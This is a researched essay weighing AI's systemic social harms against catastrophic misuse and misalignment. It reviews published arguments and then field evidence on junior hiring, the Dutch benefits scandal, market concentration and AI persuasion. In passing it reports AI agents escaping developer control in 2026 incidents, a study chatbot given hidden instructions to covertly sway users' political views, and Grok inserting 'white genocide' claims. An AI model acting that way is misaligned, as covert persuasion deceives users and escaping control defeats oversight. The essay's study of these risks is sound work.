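# Ranking the Social Harms of AI above Catastrophic Misuse and Misalignment

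## Who ranks the social harms of AI above catastrophe, and why

Researchers disagree about which harms from artificial intelligence (AI) governments, funders and scientists should deal with first. Some worry most about catastrophe. People might deliberately use AI to cause mass casualties, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack (catastrophic misuse), or an AI system might act against the intent of its developer or user on a scale that ends in global disaster (catastrophic misalignment). The most extreme danger is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Other researchers worry more about systemic harm, such as growing inequality or a slow loss of trust in the news. Systemic harm is large-scale damage to social, economic or political institutions that builds up from many uses of AI and that nobody can trace to one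 system or event.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest case for putting systemic harm first in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They call a technology "normal" if, like electricity or the internet, it transforms society, but over decades and under human control. If AI is normal in this sense, they wrote, its systemic harms become "far more important than the catastrophic ones".

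They list eleven of those harms: entrenched bias and discrimination, heavy job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, rising inequality, concentrated power, eroding social trust, a polluted information ecosystem, a declining free press, democratic backsliding, mass surveillance, and help for authoritarian rule. The list omits algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models. They raise it later as a reason against nonproliferation, meaning policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They argue that when many applications run on one model, a single flaw exposes all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

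### The argument of *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan and Kapoor spread their reasons over a long essay. Put in order, they run like this:

1. AI does its good and its harm when people deploy it, and deployment is slow. Firms and agencies have to reorganise around a new tool before it changes much. After Edison opened his first central generating station, nearly forty years passed before electricity showed up in the productivity statistics.
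2. During those decades AI works mainly as an amplifier. People and organisations use it to advance their own interests, and in doing so they enlarge the instabilities that a society already has.
3. Such harms have precedent. The Industrial Revolution crowded people into cities, where they met harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality, and the reaction helped to produce socialism and Marxism.
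4. Catastrophe needs further assumptions. An AI that misreads its orders badly enough to destroy humanity would first have to hold a series of less important jobs without anyone noticing the fault. A terrorist with a helpful chatbot would still have to get past defences that lie outside the model, such as the screening of orders for dangerous biological materials.
5. So if AI is normal technology, systemic harm deserves more concern than catastrophe.

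In the passage that contains the ranking, Narayanan and Kapoor support it only with the amplifier argument and the historical precedent, and neither is enough alone. A terrorist also uses AI to advance his own ends, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention terrorism and cyberwarfare alongside the "extractive capitalistic practices" that worry them more. Ranking everyday harms above catastrophic misuse must therefore depend on the claim that defences outside the model will hold. Slow adoption doesn't protect against such misuse, as they acknowledged in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, because an attacker need not wait for an organisation to adopt anything. The historical precedent is good evidence that powerful technologies bring social upheaval, but much weaker evidence that they bring nothing worse. Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample, and Narayanan and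 Kapoor leave military AI out of the essay that contains the ranking, though they agree it is a concern.

They call misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% probability of striking the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course or it wasn't, and more measurements resolved the uncertainty. By contrast, if an analyst puts the probability of nuclear war over the next decade at 10%, most of the uncertainty lies in how events will unfold, and no amount of observation now will remove it.

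The distinction is sound, but it supports the ranking less than it seems to. Before the extra measurements came in, anyone deciding what to do had to treat the chance of impact as 2%. The reasonable response to a speculative risk is to learn more about it quickly, which would make some research on misalignment a high priority. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, since they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right.

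Narayanan and Kapoor also hedge their conclusion more than their critics tend to notice. They state it as a conditional, describe what they take to be the median outcome among possible futures, and say outright that they have not tried to assign probabilities. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" existential risk, such as a sudden AI takeover, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller failures weaken economic and political structures until they collapse. Narayanan and Kapoor say their change of focus roughly follows this distinction, but they differ from Kasirzadeh in two ways. Kasirzadeh's account relies on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, whereas they are concerned with "the current path of capitalism". They also think the resulting harms, though extremely serious, are unlikely to be existential.

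Narayanan and Kapoor have kept this condition in their later work. Their restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), treats the long causal chain between a new capability and its effects on society as the core of the thesis, and puts much less weight on any particular forecast of those effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Someone who doubts that AI is normal can therefore accept every inference in the essay and still reject the ranking.

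Most direct opponents take that route. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits hold back its development. It also rejects the idea that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems from outside without first aligning them. If the group is right about these premises, Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion doesn't apply, but what they say about inequality or surveillance in a world where AI is a normal technology could still be true.

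The pair rank catastrophe lower but still address it. They recommend resilience, a society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm whatever its source. In 2025 they recommended it mainly as the answer to catastrophic risks, and in the later guide they concede that they should have been clearer about its use against diffuse harms. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were calling resilience the most neglected defence and describing alignment as one part of a broad portfolio.

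### The earlier argument from urgency

Two years before the essay, Narayanan had defended a similar ranking for a different reason. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement signed by the heads of leading AI companies and by many prominent scientists. It called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that other AI risks "are as important, and are much more urgent".

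Lazar and colleagues reasoned that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies among them should shut their data centres at once and hand everything to governments. But they suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and depended on a scientific advance nobody could foresee. In that case, they argued, the harms already under way should take priority. AI was already hurting particular groups of people, was sure to worsen inequality, and would give power-hungry governments and unscrupulous companies new ways to limit freedom. People could start reducing those harms immediately. They added that a society that would not do this work had little reason to trust itself with the dangers of future AI.

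Lazar and colleagues also suspected the motives of industry leaders who asked for rules against rogue AI, because those rules would cement the leaders' own position. They advised against trusting people who sell a dangerous technology to protect the public from it. They also held that whatever a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help would be able to do far sooner. The 2023 ranking is therefore narrower than the 2025 one, because it puts present harms above extinction by an autonomous machine but leaves catastrophic misuse fairly high on the list.

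Supporters of the extinction statement replied that inequality and concentrated power are bad, but that a society can in principle recover from them, unlike extinction, so "as important" is hard to accept if it refers to the size of the loss. They also argued that urgency depends on how long a remedy takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If runaway AI is twenty years away and the methods for controlling it need thirty years of research, the work is already late. A company that closed its data centres alone would hand its lead to a less careful rival, so signatories could believe their own warning, keep working, and ask governments for rules that bind every company. The point about motives also fits some signatories badly. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, had given up a well-paid post at Google to speak about the dangers.

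The argument about lead time is the strongest of these because it applies the urgency test against the people who proposed it. Its strength depends on how hard the control problem is and how early research on it can be useful. Lazar and colleagues offered no view on either question, though they recommended institutions that would reduce existing harms and be ready for new ones.

### Others who hold the ranking

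Three AI researchers at Montreal universities and a vice-president at Google reached much the same position by arguing that extinction is improbable. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, calls extinction by a rogue superintelligence "an extremely unlikely scenario". It lists the ways one species has driven another extinct, which are competing for resources, hunting, and altering the climate or habitat. AI does none of these at present. It relies on people for energy, chips and repairs, and before it could do without them somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, chip-making and the building of power stations. Each step would be visible, giving people a "checkpoint" at which to intervene. The paper argues that because the risk is so low, money, legislative time and public attention should go to surveillance, disinformation, the effects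 on workers and military misuse. It compares the case to asteroid strikes, which could end the species but on which governments spend little.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because geologists and astronomers can use craters and sky surveys to estimate how often large asteroids arrive, and no similar record exists for superintelligent machines. The argument depends more on the checkpoints, which work only if people recognise a checkpoint when they reach it and are willing to stop.

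Brookings' commentary *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) is milder. It treats existential risk as a real but remote problem that developers will eventually have to face, and recommends that policymakers and researchers give "the bulk of their time and energy" to more urgent risks while resources are tight. Much of its case rested on the claims that progress had slowed and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. Capabilities have since moved well past that description. The advice about resources could still be right, but it would need a new factual basis.

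Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender rank the social harms of AI above catastrophe for reasons that have little to do with timing. With Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, they had written "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. At the end of March 2023 the four responded to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, that called for a pause in giant AI experiments. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, issued through the research institute that Gebru founded, describes the harms of AI as "real and present" and attributes them to the people and companies that deploy automated systems. It asks regulators for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. The four also objected on moral grounds. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduced, they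 describe the Future of Life Institute as longtermist, meaning that it gives great moral weight to the far future, and associate it with a vision of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and "trillions of digital people". Somebody who rejects that vision has less reason to rank extinction above everything else, however probable it is.

Bender also argues from standards of evidence. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna contrast wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care with scenarios they regard as imaginary. They call the research behind those scenarios "junk science" because, they say, outsiders cannot reproduce it, companies hide the data, and the tests do not measure what they are supposed to measure. One of their targets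 was OpenAI's claim that its GPT-4 model could solve problems absent from its training data. Later models have shown that AI can solve such problems, contrary to Bender and Hanna's doubts. Their complaint about secrecy still applies to any risk estimate that rests on a company's unpublished evidence. Their 2025 book *The AI Con*, as summarised in Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, goes further and treats talk of doom as a sales pitch, because it credits the product with extraordinary powers and presents its makers as humanity's protectors.

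Commentators continued to make this case in the autumn of 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control in several publicised incidents. Lennard (2026) made the political argument in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that a public that must choose between apocalypse and redemption overlooks data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Ball (2026) objected in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* to relying on people who work in AI, because their predictions have mostly been wrong and their jobs make them less reliable. Grossman (2026) accepted in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* that the problems were widespread and multiplying, but denied that any of them involved "a digital demon that kills us all".

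### Expected value, and three meanings of "priority"

Most of these disputes lean on a calculation that few of the disputants carry out. The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

expected value = p₁ × v₁ + p₂ × v₂ + …

where p stands for a probability and v for the value of the outcome, negative if the outcome is a loss. Narayanan and Kapoor give a simple case. An outcome with value U and a probability of 10% counts for as much as a certain outcome worth 0.1 × U. A policymaker who follows the rule works out the sum for every option and picks the largest. The two authors think the method unusable for AI catastrophe, on the ground that nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities.

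The formula shows why a statement about the median outcome cannot settle a ranking. In an invented example, 95 of 100 equally likely futures bring a systemic loss of 10 units, and the other five bring a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The only harm in the median future is systemic. Across all 100 futures, though, systemic harm contributes 9.5 units to the expected loss (0.95 × 10) and catastrophe contributes 50 (0.05 × 1,000). Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the middle of the range and still rank the expected harms in the wrong order. To extend their ranking to the whole range, they must also claim either that catastrophic futures are rarer or milder than in this example, or that policymakers should disregard such guesses.

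Even people who agreed on a table of expected losses could disagree about what to do first, because "priority" has at least three meanings in this debate. The first is size, meaning how large a harm is once weighted by its probability. With the invented numbers, catastrophe is about five times larger. The second is urgency, meaning how much harm a delay would add. A harm that grows every year is urgent, and so is a distant one whose remedy takes decades to prepare, but a distant harm with a quick remedy can wait. The third is how much harm a funder could prevent with one more million, which depends partly on tractability, the share of a harm that an extra unit of effort removes. If the million would remove 1% of the systemic loss but only 0.01% of the catastrophic one, it would prevent either 0.095 units of systemic harm or 0.005 units of catastrophic harm, so it would prevent 19 times as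 much if spent on the smaller problem.

Writers on both sides shift between these meanings. In the 2025 essay, "far more important" reads as a claim about size. Lazar and colleagues call the rival risks equally important and base their case mainly on urgency and partly on tractability. Richards and colleagues come closest to the funder's question when they ask whether extra money, research and regulation aimed at AI's impact on labour would matter less than the same effort aimed at preventing extinction, but they note only that opinions differ. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, clearly apply the marginal test, though to a different comparison. They judge that "marginal investments in control" will probably do more good than further investments in alignment, which is compatible with any view about how large the danger is.

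Different evidence would refute a ranking by size and a ranking by marginal effect. Evidence that catastrophe is more likely than the sceptics believe directly weakens a ranking by size, but it weakens a ranking by marginal effect much less if nobody has a good way to reduce the risk by spending money. Similarly, proof that AI is already widening inequality doesn't give a funder a reason to spend money on the problem until somebody also shows that a policy can narrow it.

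### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

"Systemic", the central adjective in this debate, has a different meaning in the EU's AI Act than in the work of Narayanan and Kapoor, who reserve it for harms below the catastrophic level. The Act applies "systemic risk" to the most capable general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It defines the term as a risk that is specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities" and has a significant effect on the European market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

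Catastrophe falls within this definition. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* lists major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors alongside effects on democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content. The accompanying code of practice is more specific. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it requires developers always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. Three of the four are among the dangers that Narayanan and Kapoor rank lower. The legal scholar Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, complains that the Act makes systemic risk a "flexible yet uncertain legal category" and so builds uncertainty into the law.

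A risk can fit one of the two meanings and not the other. Under the European definition, a nerve agent made with the help of a frontier model is a systemic risk, but *AI as Normal Technology* classes it as catastrophic. Inequality caused by thousands of modest hiring tools, none of them built on the most capable models, is systemic for Narayanan and Kapoor but falls outside the European definition. A government that announces more money for "systemic risk" may therefore be funding the work that the ranking's defenders want to come second.

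### Four possible grounds

People who rank the social harms of AI above catastrophe disagree about why those harms should come first. Their reasons suggest four possible grounds for the ranking.

The simplest reason for the ranking is probability. Richards and colleagues think AI is extremely unlikely to cause extinction, and Brookings considers the risk remote. If they have underestimated it by enough, their ranking reverses. A second reason is tractability. Someone can concede much more about the danger and still put present harms first, provided that people know how to reduce those harms and don't know how to reduce the catastrophic ones. The record of what policy has achieved can confirm or undermine this argument. Bender, Hanna and Ball appeal to standards of evidence, and would give documented injuries a claim on public action that conjectures lack. Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of a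 speculative risk partly belongs here too. The last reason is values. Gebru and her co-authors reject the moral view that the loss of a vast future population outweighs what is happening to people now. Someone who shares their position could agree with a longtermist on all the facts and forecasts and still rank the harms differently.

Whether the ranking needs an estimate of how likely catastrophe is depends on which of these grounds supports it. An argument from probability needs one. An argument from tractability does too, because the benefit of spending an extra million on preventing catastrophe is a share of the expected loss, which depends on the probability. An argument from standards of evidence could avoid the estimate, but only with a defensible rule for ignoring dangers that nobody can yet measure. Values can reduce the weight given to extinction, but not to zero, because eight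 billion living people would die, so even someone who cares only about the living needs to consider how likely it is.

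## Field evidence on inequality, concentrated power and lost trust

The argument for ranking social harms first because they are documented depends on evidence that the harms happened and that AI caused them. Researchers have now studied three items on Narayanan and Kapoor's list closely enough to check both points: inequality at work, the concentration of power, and the loss of trust.

### Young workers and the missing first job

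AI could widen inequality at work by taking over the tasks that firms used to give to beginners. Much of what new graduates know comes from textbooks and written procedures, which language models are also trained on. Experienced staff know things they learned on the job, and they may become more valuable when a tool does the routine work. Firms can then stop hiring juniors without laying anyone off, so the harm falls on people who would otherwise have been hired and doesn't appear in layoff counts.

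The best-known evidence comes from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyze these records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an update of a study they first released in August 2025. They follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month and sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (1 − 0.89/1.10). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

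Several details fit the mechanism. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The gap came from reduced hiring, and base pay hardly changed. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to automate tasks, and held up where people mostly use it to assist their own work.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors nevertheless call their results descriptive, with good reason. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 percentage points to 9. The lower figure is the better guide if graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, but the higher one is better if AI harms graduates because it can do what they were taught. Exposed jobs had also boomed in 2020, and 13 points of their 30-point relative fall since then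 only reversed that boom. The ADP payroll sample may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024 it showed a gap of about 13 points, while a large national survey showed only 2, with a margin of error that includes zero.

Danish data suggest that something other than chatbots caused the fall in early-career employment in exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven highly exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared people who had taken up chatbots with similar people who had not, before and after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use cut young staff no more than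 the rest did, which is hard to explain if chatbots were responsible. However, the data end before AI agents could work for long stretches, and employers might hire less because they expect AI to do the job later, whether or not they have adopted it yet.

Both studies are limited because firms choose whether to adopt AI. Raymond and Dillon (2026) address this problem in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, which studies GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. All 5,414 firms in their sample already used GitHub to store code, and each had a contract review on a schedule fixed before Copilot existed. Buying new software is easiest at such a review because the lawyers and security staff are already involved. Firms with early reviews were therefore more likely to adopt Copilot early, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. A year after their review, these firms were 20 percentage points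 more likely to have Copilot than firms still awaiting theirs, and their monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower.

Most of the reviewed firms did not change their adoption because of the review, so the effect on those that did must be larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption cut technical hiring at those firms by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. Departures did not rise. The reviews did not affect the hiring of accountants, or technical hiring before Copilot's launch, so a general budget squeeze is an unlikely explanation. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but a finding that Copilot reduces hiring does not obviously promote the product.

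This is the best causal evidence in this debate, but it supports only a limited claim. The lost hires amount to less than 0.2% of an average firm's workforce per quarter. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 to wider economic conditions, and firms that never bought Copilot also cut back sharply. The researchers also don't know what happened to the people who weren't hired, some of whom may have found other technical work or jobs at smaller companies.

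Unemployment figures are consistent with that possibility. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined American graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class enters the market. Their unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one were included. Across richer countries, the OECD's *From resilience to risk* (2026) found that the gap between graduates' unemployment and everyone else's had been widening since before the pandemic, with no visible change in the trend when firms began to use language models heavily. The report described the models' role so far as "limited" and called this conclusion preliminary. Both sources measure unemployment, so neither would register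 the harm to a graduate who wanted to write software but now sells it.

None of these studies measures inequality across a whole society. The closest OECD figures compare real wages by industry in the United States. From early 2021 to early 2026, wages grew fastest in hotels and restaurants and fell in several better-paid industries, including finance and information, so the gap between industries narrowed. In the last year of that period, the gap stopped narrowing and finance did best. The OECD does not attribute either change to AI.

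In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI mostly helped professionals rather than replacing them, and named copywriters and translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. There is now a good case for adding junior programmers to that list. The harm to them is real, but harm to one group is far from proof that AI is making societies more unequal.

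### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

A state that can score every benefit applicant at almost no cost can accuse thousands of people at once, and its officials may be unable to explain the accusations. Critics of automated government most often illustrate this everyday worry about AI and state power with the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal.

The Netherlands pays parents an advance towards childcare, and parents pay the rest. For more than a decade, the tax authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share were entitled to nothing. A parent who had fallen a few hundred euros short could have to repay a whole year's benefit, and over several years the demands reached tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019, when it decided that the law had allowed proportionate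 repayment.

The algorithm, introduced in 2013, was a statistical model trained on past files to give applications a risk score. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they were not told why a file had received a high score. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

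Officials also chose targets without the model. In 2014 a fraud team that suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven stopped payments to the agency's clients. The National Ombudsman later criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families in that case. The tax authority refused ordinary repayment plans to parents it had labelled, often with little investigation, as acting with intent or gross negligence, and it gave courts incomplete files. In 2017 one of its lawyers advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not act on the advice.

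In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the result an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. The state promised each victim at least €30,000. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but by 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000. Paying 40,000 parents the minimum would cost €1.2 billion, before any payment for larger losses or for the children.

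One way to judge the algorithm's share of the harm is to imagine removing one cause at a time. Without the model, the Eindhoven families would still have lost their benefits, because officials had picked them by other means. If the tax authority had asked for proportionate repayment, a parent wrongly flagged by the model would have faced an intrusive check and perhaps a modest bill. The all-or-nothing rule therefore explains most of the harm's size, and the conduct of officials explains much of its duration. The model helped determine who was harmed, and it shifted the burden towards people without Dutch citizenship. The compensation figures don't allow a more exact division, because a parent's claim doesn't depend on whether the model selected their file.

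Even the human consequences are hard to trace. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had placed more than 1,600 victims' children outside the family home, a figure that shocked the country. When it compared victims with similar families in 2022, it found no indication that the scandal had made such measures more common. Many of the families were already poor or in difficulty before the scandal. That does not excuse what the tax authority did, but it shows how easily people can mistake an accurate count of these children for evidence that the scandal caused their removal.

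### A few suppliers

Power can also concentrate in the companies that build and host AI. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon received 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its estimate may be biased.

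Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares, which gives large firms extra weight. The three leading model suppliers alone contribute 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770, which is above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 American merger guidelines. The cloud market comes to roughly 1,400 to 1,600, below that threshold. Both calculations assume that the markets are sensibly defined.

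A concentrated market makes harm easier, but market shares alone don't show whether any has occurred. Those shares also change quickly. Menlo put OpenAI's share at 50% in 2023. In a survey of programmers that year, cited by Raymond and Dillon, 56% regularly used GitHub Copilot and 4.9% used its main rival for business customers. Serious competitors arrived within about two years. Three suppliers may continue to dominate, and a fault in one model could then reach many users at once, but so far no single company has kept its lead.

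In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began to insert claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. This was the clearest sign of what a supplier could do, and users noticed at once. The more serious fear is that a company might do the same thing discreetly, and two experiments from 2026 are directly relevant to that fear.

### Persuasion in the laboratory and in use

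AI might damage trust by flooding people with persuasive claims they cannot check. Some would then believe falsehoods, and others might stop believing anyone. The first step has strong experimental support. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The humans included competitive debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and could win up to £1,000.

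The AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points more than a conversation on a neutral topic did. The debaters moved it by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after coaching that let them study the AI's replies to their own past conversations. In another experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with less than 7 pence for professional fundraisers. The AI's advantage came from the volume of text it produced. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human, it only matched the coached debaters.

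People could hardly tell when a persuader was feeding them false claims, which is the more troubling result for trust. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the other side had lied. The AI's effect also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers reached again five to ten months later.

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to a persuasive conversation, often lasting a quarter of an hour. The same is true of most research in this area, including *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements. Outside studies, people use chatbots for everyday tasks such as finding recipes and working on spreadsheets.

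Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested that ordinary situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service, recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an unaltered chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

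Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the covert campaign would have moved about 1% of votes and the conversation 21%. The 1% estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

This is partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the service. But the arguments moved people who did see them by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, so passing remarks seem to have little effect even when people see them. The chatbot's instructions were restrained, and a company that trained a model to persuade could perhaps have a larger effect,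 but it would also run a greater risk of discovery. Participants with the altered chatbot already rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

These studies measure changes in opinion, but the harm on Narayanan and Kapoor's list is a decline in trust. Velez and colleagues did ask participants how much they trusted the service, and the covert campaign made no detectable difference. The Reuters Institute at Oxford, which polls people in dozens of countries, found that 44% trusted most news most of the time in 2021, 42% in 2022, and 40% in each of the next three years. Nearly all of that decline came before many people had used a chatbot. In the United States, where Gallup has asked a similar question since the 1970s, trust in the mass media fell from 68% in 1972 to 28% in 2025, and the decline was well under way before social media existed. AI may now be adding to it, but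 no one has separated its effect from those of partisan politics, failing local newspapers and other causes.

### The attribution problem

In all three cases, the share of harm attributable to AI is (H₁ − H₀)/H₁, where H₁ is the harm that occurred and H₀ is the harm that would have occurred without AI. Nobody can observe H₀, so researchers have to estimate it from otherwise similar people or firms that AI did not affect. Raymond and Dillon could use firms still waiting for their contract review, and Velez and colleagues could assign people at random. But there was no otherwise identical country without a risk model to compare with the Netherlands, and there is no group of countries that AI-generated text has not reached.

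This is a problem for the ranking because a study can isolate AI's effect most cleanly when the harm is local, recent and confined to some people, which is when it is least systemic. As a harm spreads through a society, fewer unaffected people remain for comparison. Applying Bender and Hanna's demand for reproducible evidence evenly would keep the wrongful arrests and the lost programming jobs in the ranking but exclude much of what Narayanan and Kapoor list, including democratic backsliding and eroded trust.

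Small effects are also hard to detect. With about 2,500 people answering the final survey, Velez and colleagues could only just detect a shift of 0.034 standard deviations. Detecting a shift half that size with the same confidence would require four times as many people. Yet they point out that a shift too small for any affordable study to detect could still decide a close election if it reached enough voters. A null result in such a study therefore puts an upper limit on the effect per person but doesn't settle the effect on a country.

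Field evidence is weakest for harms without precedent. Suppose that AI has a constant chance p each year of causing a global catastrophe, and that none has happened in the four years since ChatGPT's release. The probability of four years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)⁴, which equals 5% when p ≈ 53%. At 95% confidence, then, the record excludes only annual risks above about 53%, and practically everyone in the debate already believes the risk is lower than that. The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore no reason to think one unlikely. A documented harm has an advantage over catastrophe only because it is certain, since it has not been shown to be larger.

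Of the three harms, the loss of entry-level work has the strongest claim to priority on this evidence. A study with a credible design links it to AI, the people affected are identifiable, and the American shortfall has grown since 2025, so delay is harmful. That is enough to justify acting now to help young people entering exposed occupations. It doesn't show that inequality from AI is a bigger danger than an engineered pandemic, because the measured effect is confined to junior hiring for code-heavy jobs at large firms. The Dutch scandal is a strong reason to put proportionate rules and a working appeal process ahead of many other reforms, though most of that reasoning would hold even if the tax authority had never used an algorithm. The evidence on trust is too thin to justify any kind of priority. Anyone who ranks inequality, concentrated power and lost trust above catastrophe by size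 must rely on a forecast of what AI will do later, just as people who fear extinction do.

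## Models, experiments and audits on AI systems that fail alike

Forecasts about algorithmic monoculture are easier to check than most forecasts of social harm. Researchers can already put the same questions to many AI systems, compare their mistakes, and work out what would happen if employers, lenders or hospitals all relied on those systems.

### Ten employers and one model

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, they make the same mistakes, and the chance is one in ten. Researchers use the term "outcome homogenization" when the same people get the same bad result from every decision-maker.

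Ten employers that each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants make the same number of mistakes whether they share one model or err independently. If 1,000 good applicants each apply to all ten, they get about 1,000 wrongful rejections in 10,000 decisions. With independent errors, about 650 people share those rejections, and only about 13 of them get more than three. With one shared model, 100 people get ten each and the other 900 get none. Monoculture therefore adds harm only if ten rejections do more than ten times the damage of one, which is plausible for jobs because an applicant needs only one offer.

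Two simplifications affect the example's result. It treats errors as either fully independent or identical, whereas errors in real systems fall somewhere in between. It also lets employers reject everyone below a fixed score, although most employers have jobs to fill.

### When a more accurate algorithm lowers the quality of hires

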